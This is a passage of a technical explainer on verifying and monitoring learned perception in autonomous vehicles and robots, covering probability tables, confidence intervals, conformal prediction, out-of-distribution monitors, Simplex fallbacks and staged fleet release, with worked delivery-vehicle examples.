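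A tracker remembers objects from earlier pictures, which changes which sequence of misses is dangerous. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Engineers can estimate how often such a run occurs by counting the encounters that contain one. The 30,000 failure-free encounters that would support the delivery vehicle's limit include 300,000 pictures, but the pictures don't count as 300,000 independent tests.

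### Replacing perception with a table of probabilities

Contracts treat the detector's failures separately from what the vehicle does next. In a closed-loop analysis, engineers instead track how each perception error changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next camera image. They can't include every possible image in a system model, so they replace the camera and the network with a perception abstraction, a table of how often the network produces each output in each situation.

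*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted its answers. The table gives the results for heading.

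| Actual heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table, and a similar one for position, with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. A model checker, a program that examines all the paths through a system model, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

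In one such path, an aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. According to the two tables, the probability that it wrongly turns right is 27%. It is then to the right of the line and heading right, and the probability that it turns right again is 3.7%. The second turn takes it past the permitted angle. The probability of this path is therefore 27% × 3.7% ≈ 1%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the second error doesn't depend on the first, given the aircraft's position. But a shadow on the taxiway may appear in both pictures. If such shadows cause one in five of the first errors and always cause the second as well, the probability of the path is more than 5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test pictures are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in use, and they leave relaxing this assumption to later research.

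The table's entries are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit. Without intervals, an analysis of 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

### Allowing for error in the table

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each probability with an interval. For a car approaching an obstacle, they divide the distance into ranges and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident in 20 intervals at once, they need 99.75% confidence in each. They then widen the intervals because detection may be easier at one end of a range than at the other. The model checker uses the worst values in the intervals to get a lower limit on safety.

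An experiment in the CARLA simulator tested this method with the object detector YOLO11. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The calculated limits contained the observed crash rate at every range width tested. The limits from an earlier method, which used single estimates instead of intervals, never contained it.

This is good evidence for using intervals, but the test was narrow. The 181,000 pictures used to compute the intervals came from only 500 drives towards the same model of car, a red Toyota Prius. The interval formula treats each picture as an independent trial, and the abstraction assumes that detection depends only on the current state, not on earlier misses. The intervals account for the uncertainty from having too few pictures, but not for the possibility that these assumptions are wrong.

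Engineers can bound the size of the error in a network's distance estimates. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with bounds that vary with the system's state. The method relies on a new error from the same source being equally likely to have any rank among the recorded ones. With 999 recorded errors, there is at least a 99.9% probability that the next one is no larger than the largest of them. Engineers can then calculate every position the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the bounds.

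All these estimates can become wrong in new surroundings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate abstraction for each environmental condition, so that a common condition doesn't hide errors in a rare one. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate contract for each situation, with a degree of belief that the component will meet the guarantee. So far it covers only individual components and leaves combining their contracts to later work.

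In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check whether an old abstraction still applies in new surroundings. They collect data there and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time.

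In a simulated navigation task, their check gave 65% to 78% confidence in four unchanged environments and zero in ten altered ones. The system's success rate in the altered environments was at most about 50%, and the researchers left out smaller changes that they couldn't label clearly. They reported the median confidence over all states, which for the delivery vehicle could hide a bad result in the few states where a person is close. Their guarantee for new surroundings applies to the most cautious version of the method, which uses the lowest confidence instead of the median. The lowest confidence is often very low in practice because some states have little data.

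The guaranteed success rate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the space into tiles. For the same task, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the system model is too coarse, not that the system is dangerous.

### Scenario languages

Engineers also need an explicit model of the surroundings. They write it as a short program in a scenario language such as Scenic. The program defines the objects in a scene, their positions and their behaviour, with probabilities for whatever varies. Each run produces a concrete scenario for a simulator.

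A Scenic program defines how likely each concrete scenario is, whereas a logical scenario gives only ranges of values. Engineers can therefore use a Scenic program to estimate a failure probability. The estimate applies to real roads only if the program's probabilities match the operational profile and the simulator is accurate enough.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines Scenic with contracts. In its example, a car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if the air is clear. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 40 metres and the radar reports 39.5 metres, the laser 40.4 and the camera 12, the median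 is 39.5.

The engineers can prove this and spend their simulated tests on the remaining conditions. Suppose the proof covers 80% of encounters. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 tests without a failure in the other 20% would support a bound of one in 1,000 on the failure probability there, and so one in 5,000 overall. The same number of tests spread over all conditions would support an overall bound of only one in 1,000. Vin and colleagues likewise got stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same computing budget. The gain depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the method assumes are true.

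### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. Ellis and colleagues keep this shape and assign methods for learned components to its stages. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W instead, which adds machine learning steps in the middle.

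In the W-shaped process, engineers derive requirements for the learned component and its data from the whole system's requirements. They collect and check the data, train the network and verify it. They then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. For the delivery vehicle, the 19.1 metres would become a requirement on the training and test data, which would need enough pictures of people between 19.1 and 30 metres away.

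EASA first published guidance on machine learning in 2021, in a non-binding concept paper. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on a first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that closed-loop analysis could help with the quantitative evaluation that certification will need.

### Specifications written by foundation models

Writing contracts and scenarios takes a lot of expert work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes giving part of this work to foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. The foundation models would draft requirements, contracts, system models and tests from regulations, design documents and accident reports. Other programs would then check the drafts and return any errors for correction.

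The checks depend on what the foundation model has produced. A parser can check a formula's grammar, and a solver can check whether its requirements contradict each other. A verifier may be able to prove that a translated program behaves like the original. Engineers can compare a drafted system model with recordings of the real system.

It is harder to check whether a formula expresses what people meant. For example, a language model might translate "the vehicle must brake for pedestrians" as "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the vehicle brakes". The formula is grammatical and consistent, and engineers could prove that the braking software satisfies it. But the vehicle could satisfy the formula and still hit a pedestrian the detector misses. The agenda therefore calls for human review and a record that links each formula to its source.

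Researchers have already demonstrated some of these steps. The agenda describes TARGET, which translates traffic rules into a restricted language, checks the result and turns it into simulator scenarios. SAFE does much the same with accident reports and road sketches. Both systems produce tests, so a mistranslation may waste a simulation or leave a gap in testing. A mistranslated contract can be worse, because engineers may rely on a proof of the wrong requirement.

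Combining such steps into assurance for a complete vehicle is still a proposal. The agenda's open problems include verified planners built with foundation models and rules for combining proofs with test statistics. Another goal is to let engineers replace a learned component and recheck only the affected contracts. This would save a lot of work after each retraining, but only if the contracts cover everything the other parts rely on. For example, a retrained detector could meet the limit on missed pedestrians but report people who aren't there, causing needless braking, which the contract in the table doesn't limit.

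## Runtime monitoring and fallback

The contracts for the delivery vehicle hold only under their assumptions, such as daylight and a road without ice. A runtime monitor checks the system as it runs and signals when an assumption or safety condition no longer holds. The vehicle can then switch to a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as driving slowly or stopping.

Some monitors watch the inputs, such as camera images, and some watch the learned component's uncertainty or internal state. Others check the outputs against a rule or look for slow drift over many uses.

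### Inputs and internal state

The simplest input monitor checks whether a measurement is within a permitted range. For example, a light sensor can show that it is getting dark. This works only for conditions that engineers have listed in advance. To detect other unfamiliar images, a monitor can calculate how far each image is from the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how measurements normally vary together:

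distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary and how closely they are related.

Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the two is 0.8, so bright images usually have high contrast. An image with brightness 120 and contrast 55 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1.1 from the training average. With a contrast of 45 instead, the squared distance is 10, although each measurement is still only one standard deviation from its average. A bright image with low contrast is unusual and may show fog. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 9.2 flags this image and about 1% of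 ordinary ones.

Engineers can calculate the same distance from the outputs of neurons inside the network. A simpler monitor, Outside-the-Box, only records the range of each neuron's outputs for each class. Suppose that for training images of people, one neuron always gave values from 2 to 5 and another gave values from 0 to 1. If the network classifies a new image as a person and these neurons produce 3 and 4, the monitor raises an alarm because 4 is outside the second neuron's range. A single misclassified training image with the values 3 and 4 would widen that range and prevent the alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore left out misclassified training images. On average, the monitor then caught 77% of the network's errors instead of 75%, and the share of correct alarms stayed at about 68%.

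A monitor can also use the probability that the network assigns to its answer. If the pedestrian detector gives a score of 0.55, it is nearly undecided, and a monitor that requires at least 0.8 for either answer will signal. This monitor will miss any error the detector makes with high confidence. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) instead trains a monitor on labelled examples to predict directly when an object detector has missed a person.

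### Rules on the outputs

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and industry publications. One of the methods they describe is a fixed rule on the outputs, such as braking when an object is within the safety distance. Engineers can write such rules precisely in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

G (p → F[0, 0.1] b)

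Here p means that the detector reports a person within the stopping distance, and b means that the software commands full braking. G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". The monitor starts a timer whenever p becomes true without b. If the software commands braking before 0.1 seconds have passed, the monitor resets the timer; otherwise, it signals a violation. Without the time limit, the monitor could never detect a violation, because the software could always brake later.

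The vehicle also satisfies this rule if the detector misses the person. Checking that people don't vanish between video frames can catch some of these misses, but not those where the detector never reports the person at all.

### Drift over many uses

To find slow drift, a monitor compares a recent sample of data with an older one. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For each value x, it calculates the share of each sample that is at or below x, and then takes the largest difference:

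D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose that the monitor compares the brightness of 1,000 training images with that of 1,000 images from the past week. The largest difference is at a brightness of 90, where the shares are 10% and 18%, so D is 0.08. If both samples came from the same distribution, D would exceed

1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.061

only about 5% of the time, so the monitor signals. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 19 publications used this test to detect changes in input data, more than used any other named measure.

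The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the images are independent, and a thousand images from the same few streets are not. It also applies to each test separately, so a monitor that tests 40 measurements every week will raise about two false alarms a week. With a million images in each sample, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm, even if it has no effect on the detector. A drift alarm is therefore a reason for engineers to investigate, but it comes too late to protect pedestrians from immediate detection errors.

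### Missed and false alarms

A monitor is itself a classifier, and it can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the monitor flags 99% of the hazardous images and 1% of the harmless ones. A million images then include 100 hazardous ones, of which it flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless images. The share of alarms that are correct is

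99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

At ten images a second, the vehicle gets a false alarm about every 10 seconds. If it stopped each time, it would make very few deliveries. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% per image, or one false alarm about every 17 minutes.

The monitor could wait for three flagged images in a row before raising an alarm. If its mistakes were independent, it would still catch 97% of the hazards that last for three images, and about 99% of its alarms would be correct. But a wet leaf on the lens can make the monitor wrongly flag every image until someone removes the leaf. Waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 2.2 metres at full speed.

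Alarms that are usually false can still be useful if responding to them causes little disruption. Slowing down slightly a hundred times to avoid one collision may be worthwhile, but a hundred emergency stops would probably cause new collisions. Engineers therefore have to choose the alarm threshold and the response together.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor that relies on a network's own probabilities can be unreliable because those probabilities are often inaccurate. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using the network's errors on separate labelled examples, called calibration data, to produce a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

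Suppose that a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers want a range that is right at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 calibration examples that the network hasn't been trained on, measure the error on each, and sort the errors by size. In general, for n examples and a permitted failure probability α, they take the error with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres and the network estimates a distance of 20 metres, the range is 18.8 to 21.2 metres. A cautious monitor would use the lower end, which is already less than the 19.1 metres the vehicle needs to stop.

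The guarantee is

Pr(the true value is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

It requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network gets a wide range.

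In fog, the new error is more likely to be one of the largest, so the argument fails. If fog doubles every error, the 1.2-metre range covers only cases where the error would have been at most 0.6 metres in clear weather. If those make up 60% of cases, coverage is 60% instead of 90%. Successive images from one drive are also not exchangeable with calibration images from many drives, because they share the same weather and often the same pedestrian.

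Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average over all cases. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the range could be right for 95% of adults and only 45% of children and still be right 90% of the time overall. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, the method also needs at least 9,999 calibration examples.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. Guérin and colleagues object that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting wrong outputs. For example, the delivery vehicle's detector may recognise a pedestrian in unusual orange light, which makes an alarm unnecessary. It may also mistake a 1.2-metre child for a litter bin in ordinary daylight, and the monitor would raise no alarm because the image is too similar to the training data.

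It is also unclear when an input should count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened a set of test pictures, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and finally 38%. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard four correct answers for every wrong one at the first level of brightening.

They then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They combined two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, and used the known labels to reject every unfamiliar picture and accept every familiar one. The detector did best on pictures of objects that the network had no class for, because the network's answer is then always wrong. Even on these pictures, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on altered pictures and adversarial attacks.

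The 7% depends on how many of the test pictures were unfamiliar, and it could be far higher in use. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the network gets all of these wrong, along with 5% of the familiar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs misses 83% of the errors.

Real detectors also have trouble recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two were similar. In larger networks, using only the most informative features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding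 these features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the best features for one set of pictures worked less well on others.

Li and colleagues also criticise monitors that use the network's uncertainty, because a familiar but ambiguous picture can make a network uncertain. The objection is fair if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it matters less for the delivery vehicle, which should slow down for a half-hidden figure however familiar the scene is. Errors the network makes with high confidence are a problem for both aims.

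### What a monitor can learn without unfamiliar examples

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no program trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, even as the number of examples grows. The difficulty comes from overlap between the two kinds of data. If an image could be either familiar or unfamiliar, the best decision depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur in use, which the program cannot learn from its training data.

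They found that detection can be impossible even without overlap, but is possible under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extended the impossibility results to AUC, a measure that does not depend on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. They concluded that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

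Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result but also found more cases in which detection is possible. For example, it is possible when there is a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every familiar input differs from every unfamiliar one by more than 10 units on some scale, a program can accept everything within 10 units of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows.

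Fog has no such gap because it thickens gradually. However, the impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle anything, and engineers who already know that fog is a problem can collect foggy images and train a monitor to recognise it.

Recent work therefore combines several monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three threats and applies the scheme to a network that detects runways during landing. For the delivery vehicle, driving at night would be outside the operational design domain. Fog might be inside the domain but missing from the training data. The child in daylight is inside the domain and resembles the training data, but this particular network cannot handle the case.

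EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal representation. The monitor rejects an answer if the internal features that normally support such answers are absent, even when the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence is high.

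Combining monitors also helps with language models. Developers often use a guard model, a second network that checks requests and answers for safety problems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the share of safety problems caught rose by 4 to 7 percentage points when detectors of unfamiliar inputs were added. A small guard model with such a detector did better than one 20 times larger without it.

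### Estimating risk in advance

A monitor is most useful if it signals before anything goes wrong. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the system will violate a safety rule within a set number of steps. They use a hidden Markov model, in which the system's true state changes at random and the monitor receives only noisy observations of it.

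Consider a person at the kerb who is either waiting or about to cross. Before looking, the monitor assigns a 10% probability to "about to cross". The camera then shows the person facing the road, which 80% of people about to cross do and 20% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If half of the people about to cross step out within two seconds, and the others never do, the risk is about 15%. But engineers rarely know such a probability exactly. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability from recorded runs and use the values that give the highest risk. With an interval of 40% to 60% instead of 50%, the monitor reports a risk of 18%. A vehicle that slows down when the risk exceeds 16% would therefore slow down with the interval but not with the single estimate.

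The intervals narrow as the number of recorded runs grows, and the estimates approach those of an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities. This result holds only if the engineers have included the right states. If children step out more often than adults, and the states don't distinguish the two, more data will not correct the estimate for children.

In simulated tests with robots and a landing aircraft, the interval method almost always estimated the risk at or above the ideal monitor's value. In one test, the same type of system model with single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases. A monitor that used conformal prediction did much worse than the interval method, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its being designed for systems without random behaviour. In one version of the two largest airport scenarios, every method's estimates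 were far from the ideal ones, and the larger scenario, with about 21,500 states, did not finish within 12 hours. A model of a real street would have many more states.

### Switching to a fallback

Scheerer (2023), in *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, notes that methods for detecting a network's errors often don't specify what the system should do after detecting one. The Simplex architecture is a common solution. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a form of it in which a learned controller operates the system under a monitor, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary. Engineers also call these parts the doer, the checker and the fallback.

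The design depends on the set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. In each cycle, the parts do the following:

1. The doer proposes a command u, such as keeping the current speed.
2. The checker calculates Reach(x, u), the set of all states the vehicle could be in at the next check if it starts in state x and carries out u.
3. If Reach(x, u) lies entirely within R, the vehicle carries out the command.
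4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

The engineers have to prove that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe starting from any state in R, and that Reach includes everything the real vehicle could do. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays safe, because the checker allows only commands that keep it in R. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the doer, which is the main advantage of the design when the doer is a neural network.

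The delivery vehicle must start braking 19.1 metres from a standing person to stop 1 metre short. If the checker runs ten times a second, the vehicle travels 1.1 metres between checks, so the checker has to switch to the fallback at 20.2 metres. If it lets the vehicle continue at 19.5 metres, the vehicle will be 18.4 metres away at the next check and stop only 0.3 metres from the person.

The time left to act also limits which monitors are useful. When the vehicle first detects someone at 30 metres, it has about a second before it must start braking. A monitor that waits for three images can work within that time, but one that needs two seconds of video cannot.

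Like the earlier proofs about braking, this one takes the distance to the person as given. If the checker relies on the same detector as the doer and the detector misses someone, nothing activates the fallback. The checker therefore needs a separate source of information, such as a radar, and even then the two sources may fail together.

### When stopping is dangerous

In the example, the fallback is full braking, which is right when a person is 20 metres ahead but can cause a collision after a false alarm. Suppose a van is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if the van then brakes as hard as the delivery vehicle, it hits the vehicle at a relative speed of about 7.5 metres per second, or 17 miles per hour. If the delivery vehicle slows at 2 metres per second squared instead of 5, the van can easily avoid it, but the delivery vehicle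 would need about 38 metres to stop safely in front of a person.

Different alarms need different fallbacks. If the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, the vehicle may have to brake hard. If an image merely looks unfamiliar and the road seems clear, slowing down gently is probably better. Where the vehicle stops also matters, since stopping on a level crossing can be more dangerous than driving on.

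*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robots. Stopping immediately can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone, and a controlled transition suited to the task may be safer. Such a transition is harder to prove safe than an immediate stop. If a vehicle is designed to pull over, its engineers have to show that it can reach a safe place with whatever sensors still work, and the fault that caused the alarm may have disabled the camera it needs.

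A fallback can also be a person, who may make mistakes too, as Waymo's remote assistant did in the Austin school-bus incident.

### When the true outcome comes late or never

The most direct way to monitor a learned component is to compare its outputs with what happened. The delivery vehicle can do this for its prediction of whether a person will step off the kerb, because the answer is known within seconds. A bank that predicts whether customers will repay their loans may have to wait a year. If its error rate rises from 5% to 10% on 100 loans a day, it will have made about 1,800 additional mistakes before the first of the extra defaults appears in its figures. Some errors may never be discovered, such as when the detector misses a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

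Industry publications in the review by Naveed and colleagues mentioned missing labels as a reason for their work almost three times as often as academic studies did. Nearly half of the methods reviewed don't need labels. They check for changes in the inputs or in a network's confidence, or compare its outputs with those of a second network.

These substitutes can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. In a recession, the bank may receive the same kinds of applications and make the same predictions, while more customers fail to repay. Tests on the applications and predictions alone can't reveal this, because neither has changed.

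Regular audits can provide some true outcomes. For the delivery vehicle, people could watch randomly chosen stretches of video, including those in which the detector reported nobody. An audit of 300 encounters could reveal a serious deterioration but, by the 3/p rule, would be too small to confirm a limit of one miss in 10,000.

There is little evidence of how well monitors work in practice. Of the publications Naveed and colleagues reviewed, just over half evaluated their methods in laboratory conditions such as simulations or academic case studies, and almost a quarter proposed a solution without evaluating it. Only about 13% evaluated their methods in industry or with practitioners.

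## Staged release and updates after release

Developers can learn from a system in real use while limiting the harm it can do. They can record its outputs without acting on them, give it to a few users first, or restrict the conditions in which it operates.

### Limiting exposure

In shadow running, the new system receives real inputs, but its outputs only go into a log. The makers of the delivery vehicle could put the camera and detector in a van with a human driver and look for encounters in which the driver braked but the detector reported nobody. This tests the detector on real streets without adding risk for pedestrians. It can't show how the driverless vehicle would behave, because the driver's decisions determine what the camera sees next. If the driver brakes just as the detector reports a person, nobody knows whether the van would otherwise have hit them. Engineers have to simulate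 what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked, and the result may not be definitive, as Salako and Muhammad point out.

In a limited release, a small share of users gets the new system. Ten delivery vehicles that each have 50 encounters a day will have 3,500 in total in a week. By the 3/p rule, a week without a miss rules out miss rates above about one in 1,200. The release can therefore expose a serious fault quickly but will probably not expose a rare one. The results can also mislead if all ten vehicles work in an easy district.

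A controlled comparison, or A/B test, assigns the old and new versions to users at random and runs them at the same time, so a week of rain affects both groups equally. Detecting a small difference in the rate of a rare event requires a large sample. If the old version misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the new one misses two, the makers need about 235,000 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 vehicles in each group, that takes 47 days. The comparison can also only detect changes in what the makers measure.

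Developers can also widen the operating conditions step by step, for example from dry daylight to rain and then to darkness. Each step needs its own evidence, since a month without incidents in dry weather shows little about how the system will perform in rain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) recommends judging a robot separately in each safety-critical scenario, by measures such as missed deadlines and fallback outcomes, against criteria set in advance. Without such criteria, a team may expand the conditions after a week that happened to go well.

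### Bootstrapping confidence

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a formula for how far developers can expand operation after a safe start. They call the process confidence bootstrapping. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more.

The method bounds the probability of getting through a stated amount of future operation without a mishap. It doesn't require proof that the failure rate is low enough for the system's whole life. In its simplest form, the engineers start with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults and will never cause a mishap. If it does have such faults, it causes a mishap with an unknown probability q per use. After T_past uses without a mishap, the probability that the next T_fut will also be free of mishaps is at least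 the lowest value, over all q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past + T_fut)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T_past]

Suppose that the delivery vehicle's makers start with P = 92% and have seen 10,000 encounters without a mishap. They want to know about the next 50,000. The least favourable q is about one in 27,000. A vehicle that bad has a 69% chance of getting through the first 10,000 encounters, but only an 11% chance of getting through all 60,000. The result is

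(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 95%

If the makers accept a 5% risk of a mishap, they can plan for five times as much operation as they have already seen. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon. In their figures for a 95% chance of no mishap, it depends heavily on the initial confidence.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence required |
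|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The clean record adds almost nothing for a 100-fold step, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, but it adds more for smaller steps.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If clean operation supports five times as much further operation, one clean year supports five more years with a constant fleet. If the fleet grows from nothing by the same number of vehicles each month, its total operation grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its first-year level after √6 ≈ 2.45 years, so one clean year supports only about another year and a half.

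Expanding a fleet suddenly can sharply reduce how long its past operation can support future operation. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, five vehicles operate for two years, which is enough to support another 120 months at the same fleet size. If the owner then adds ten vehicles a month, the larger fleet uses up that amount of operation in about 10 months. If the owner adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it lasts more than 15 months.

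### The assumptions, and who bears the early risk

Few engineers would be 92% confident that a learned pedestrian detector has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory. For a car on public roads, they instead use confidence that the accident rate is below some small bound. In their example, engineers who are 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and who accept a 10% risk of a mishap, can run one test car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. The calculation ignores the small remaining accident rate, which is a reasonable approximation for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

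Like the 3/p rule, the method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. A single test car can't visit every region where the fleet will operate, so even an accurately reported record without mishaps may come from conditions that don't represent the fleet's. A single mishap also removes all the confidence gained. That is reasonable early on, but even an acceptable vehicle will eventually have a mishap if it drives far enough, and this version of the method can't distinguish it from an unacceptable one.

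A more basic difficulty is that before the first trip, the method guarantees only the initial confidence, so the makers with P = 92% can't yet meet their own 95% target. The 5% limit also applies to each decision separately. Engineers who start at 50% can meet it at every stage, with each stage a fifth as long as all operation so far, even though they began with an even chance that the vehicle is faulty and will eventually cause a mishap. The first people exposed are pedestrians in the pilot district, who didn't choose to take part, while most of the benefit goes to the company and later users.

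In *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that bootstrapping, or using clean test miles to justify more testing, exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased release of updates has the same problem. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping does not make it safe. Koopman would build confidence step by step on the vehicle's safety case rather than on its testing.

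Koopman's objection is a strong argument against using bootstrapping as a reason to start, but a weaker one against limiting the scale when there are other reasons to start. A small fleet limits the harm if the decision to start was wrong, although it doesn't make that decision any better. Suppose each vehicle meets 50 pedestrians a day and misses one in 1,000, and its makers need a day to discover this and stop the fleet. In that day, ten vehicles will miss an average of 0.5 pedestrians, and 1,000 vehicles will miss an average of 50.

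Some uncertainty at release is probably unavoidable. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept less confidence at release if monitoring afterwards is stricter. They also require as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, so a pilot without problems would not be enough on its own.

### When an update breaks what worked

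Staged release is also useful for updates, because any change to the configuration can invalidate earlier results. An update can improve the average result and still cause many regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose that the delivery vehicle's makers retrain the detector and run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded encounters.

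| | New version detects the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects the person | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version misses the person | 50 | 50 |

The old version misses 100 people and the new one 80, so the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. But the new version also misses 30 people whom the old one detected. Suppose that 24 of them are children on scooters, who appear in 100 of the encounters. If the old version missed only one such child, and the new version misses that child too, the miss rate for this group rises from 1% to 25%. Someone who looked only at the average over all encounters would release the update, which would make a street with a school much more dangerous.

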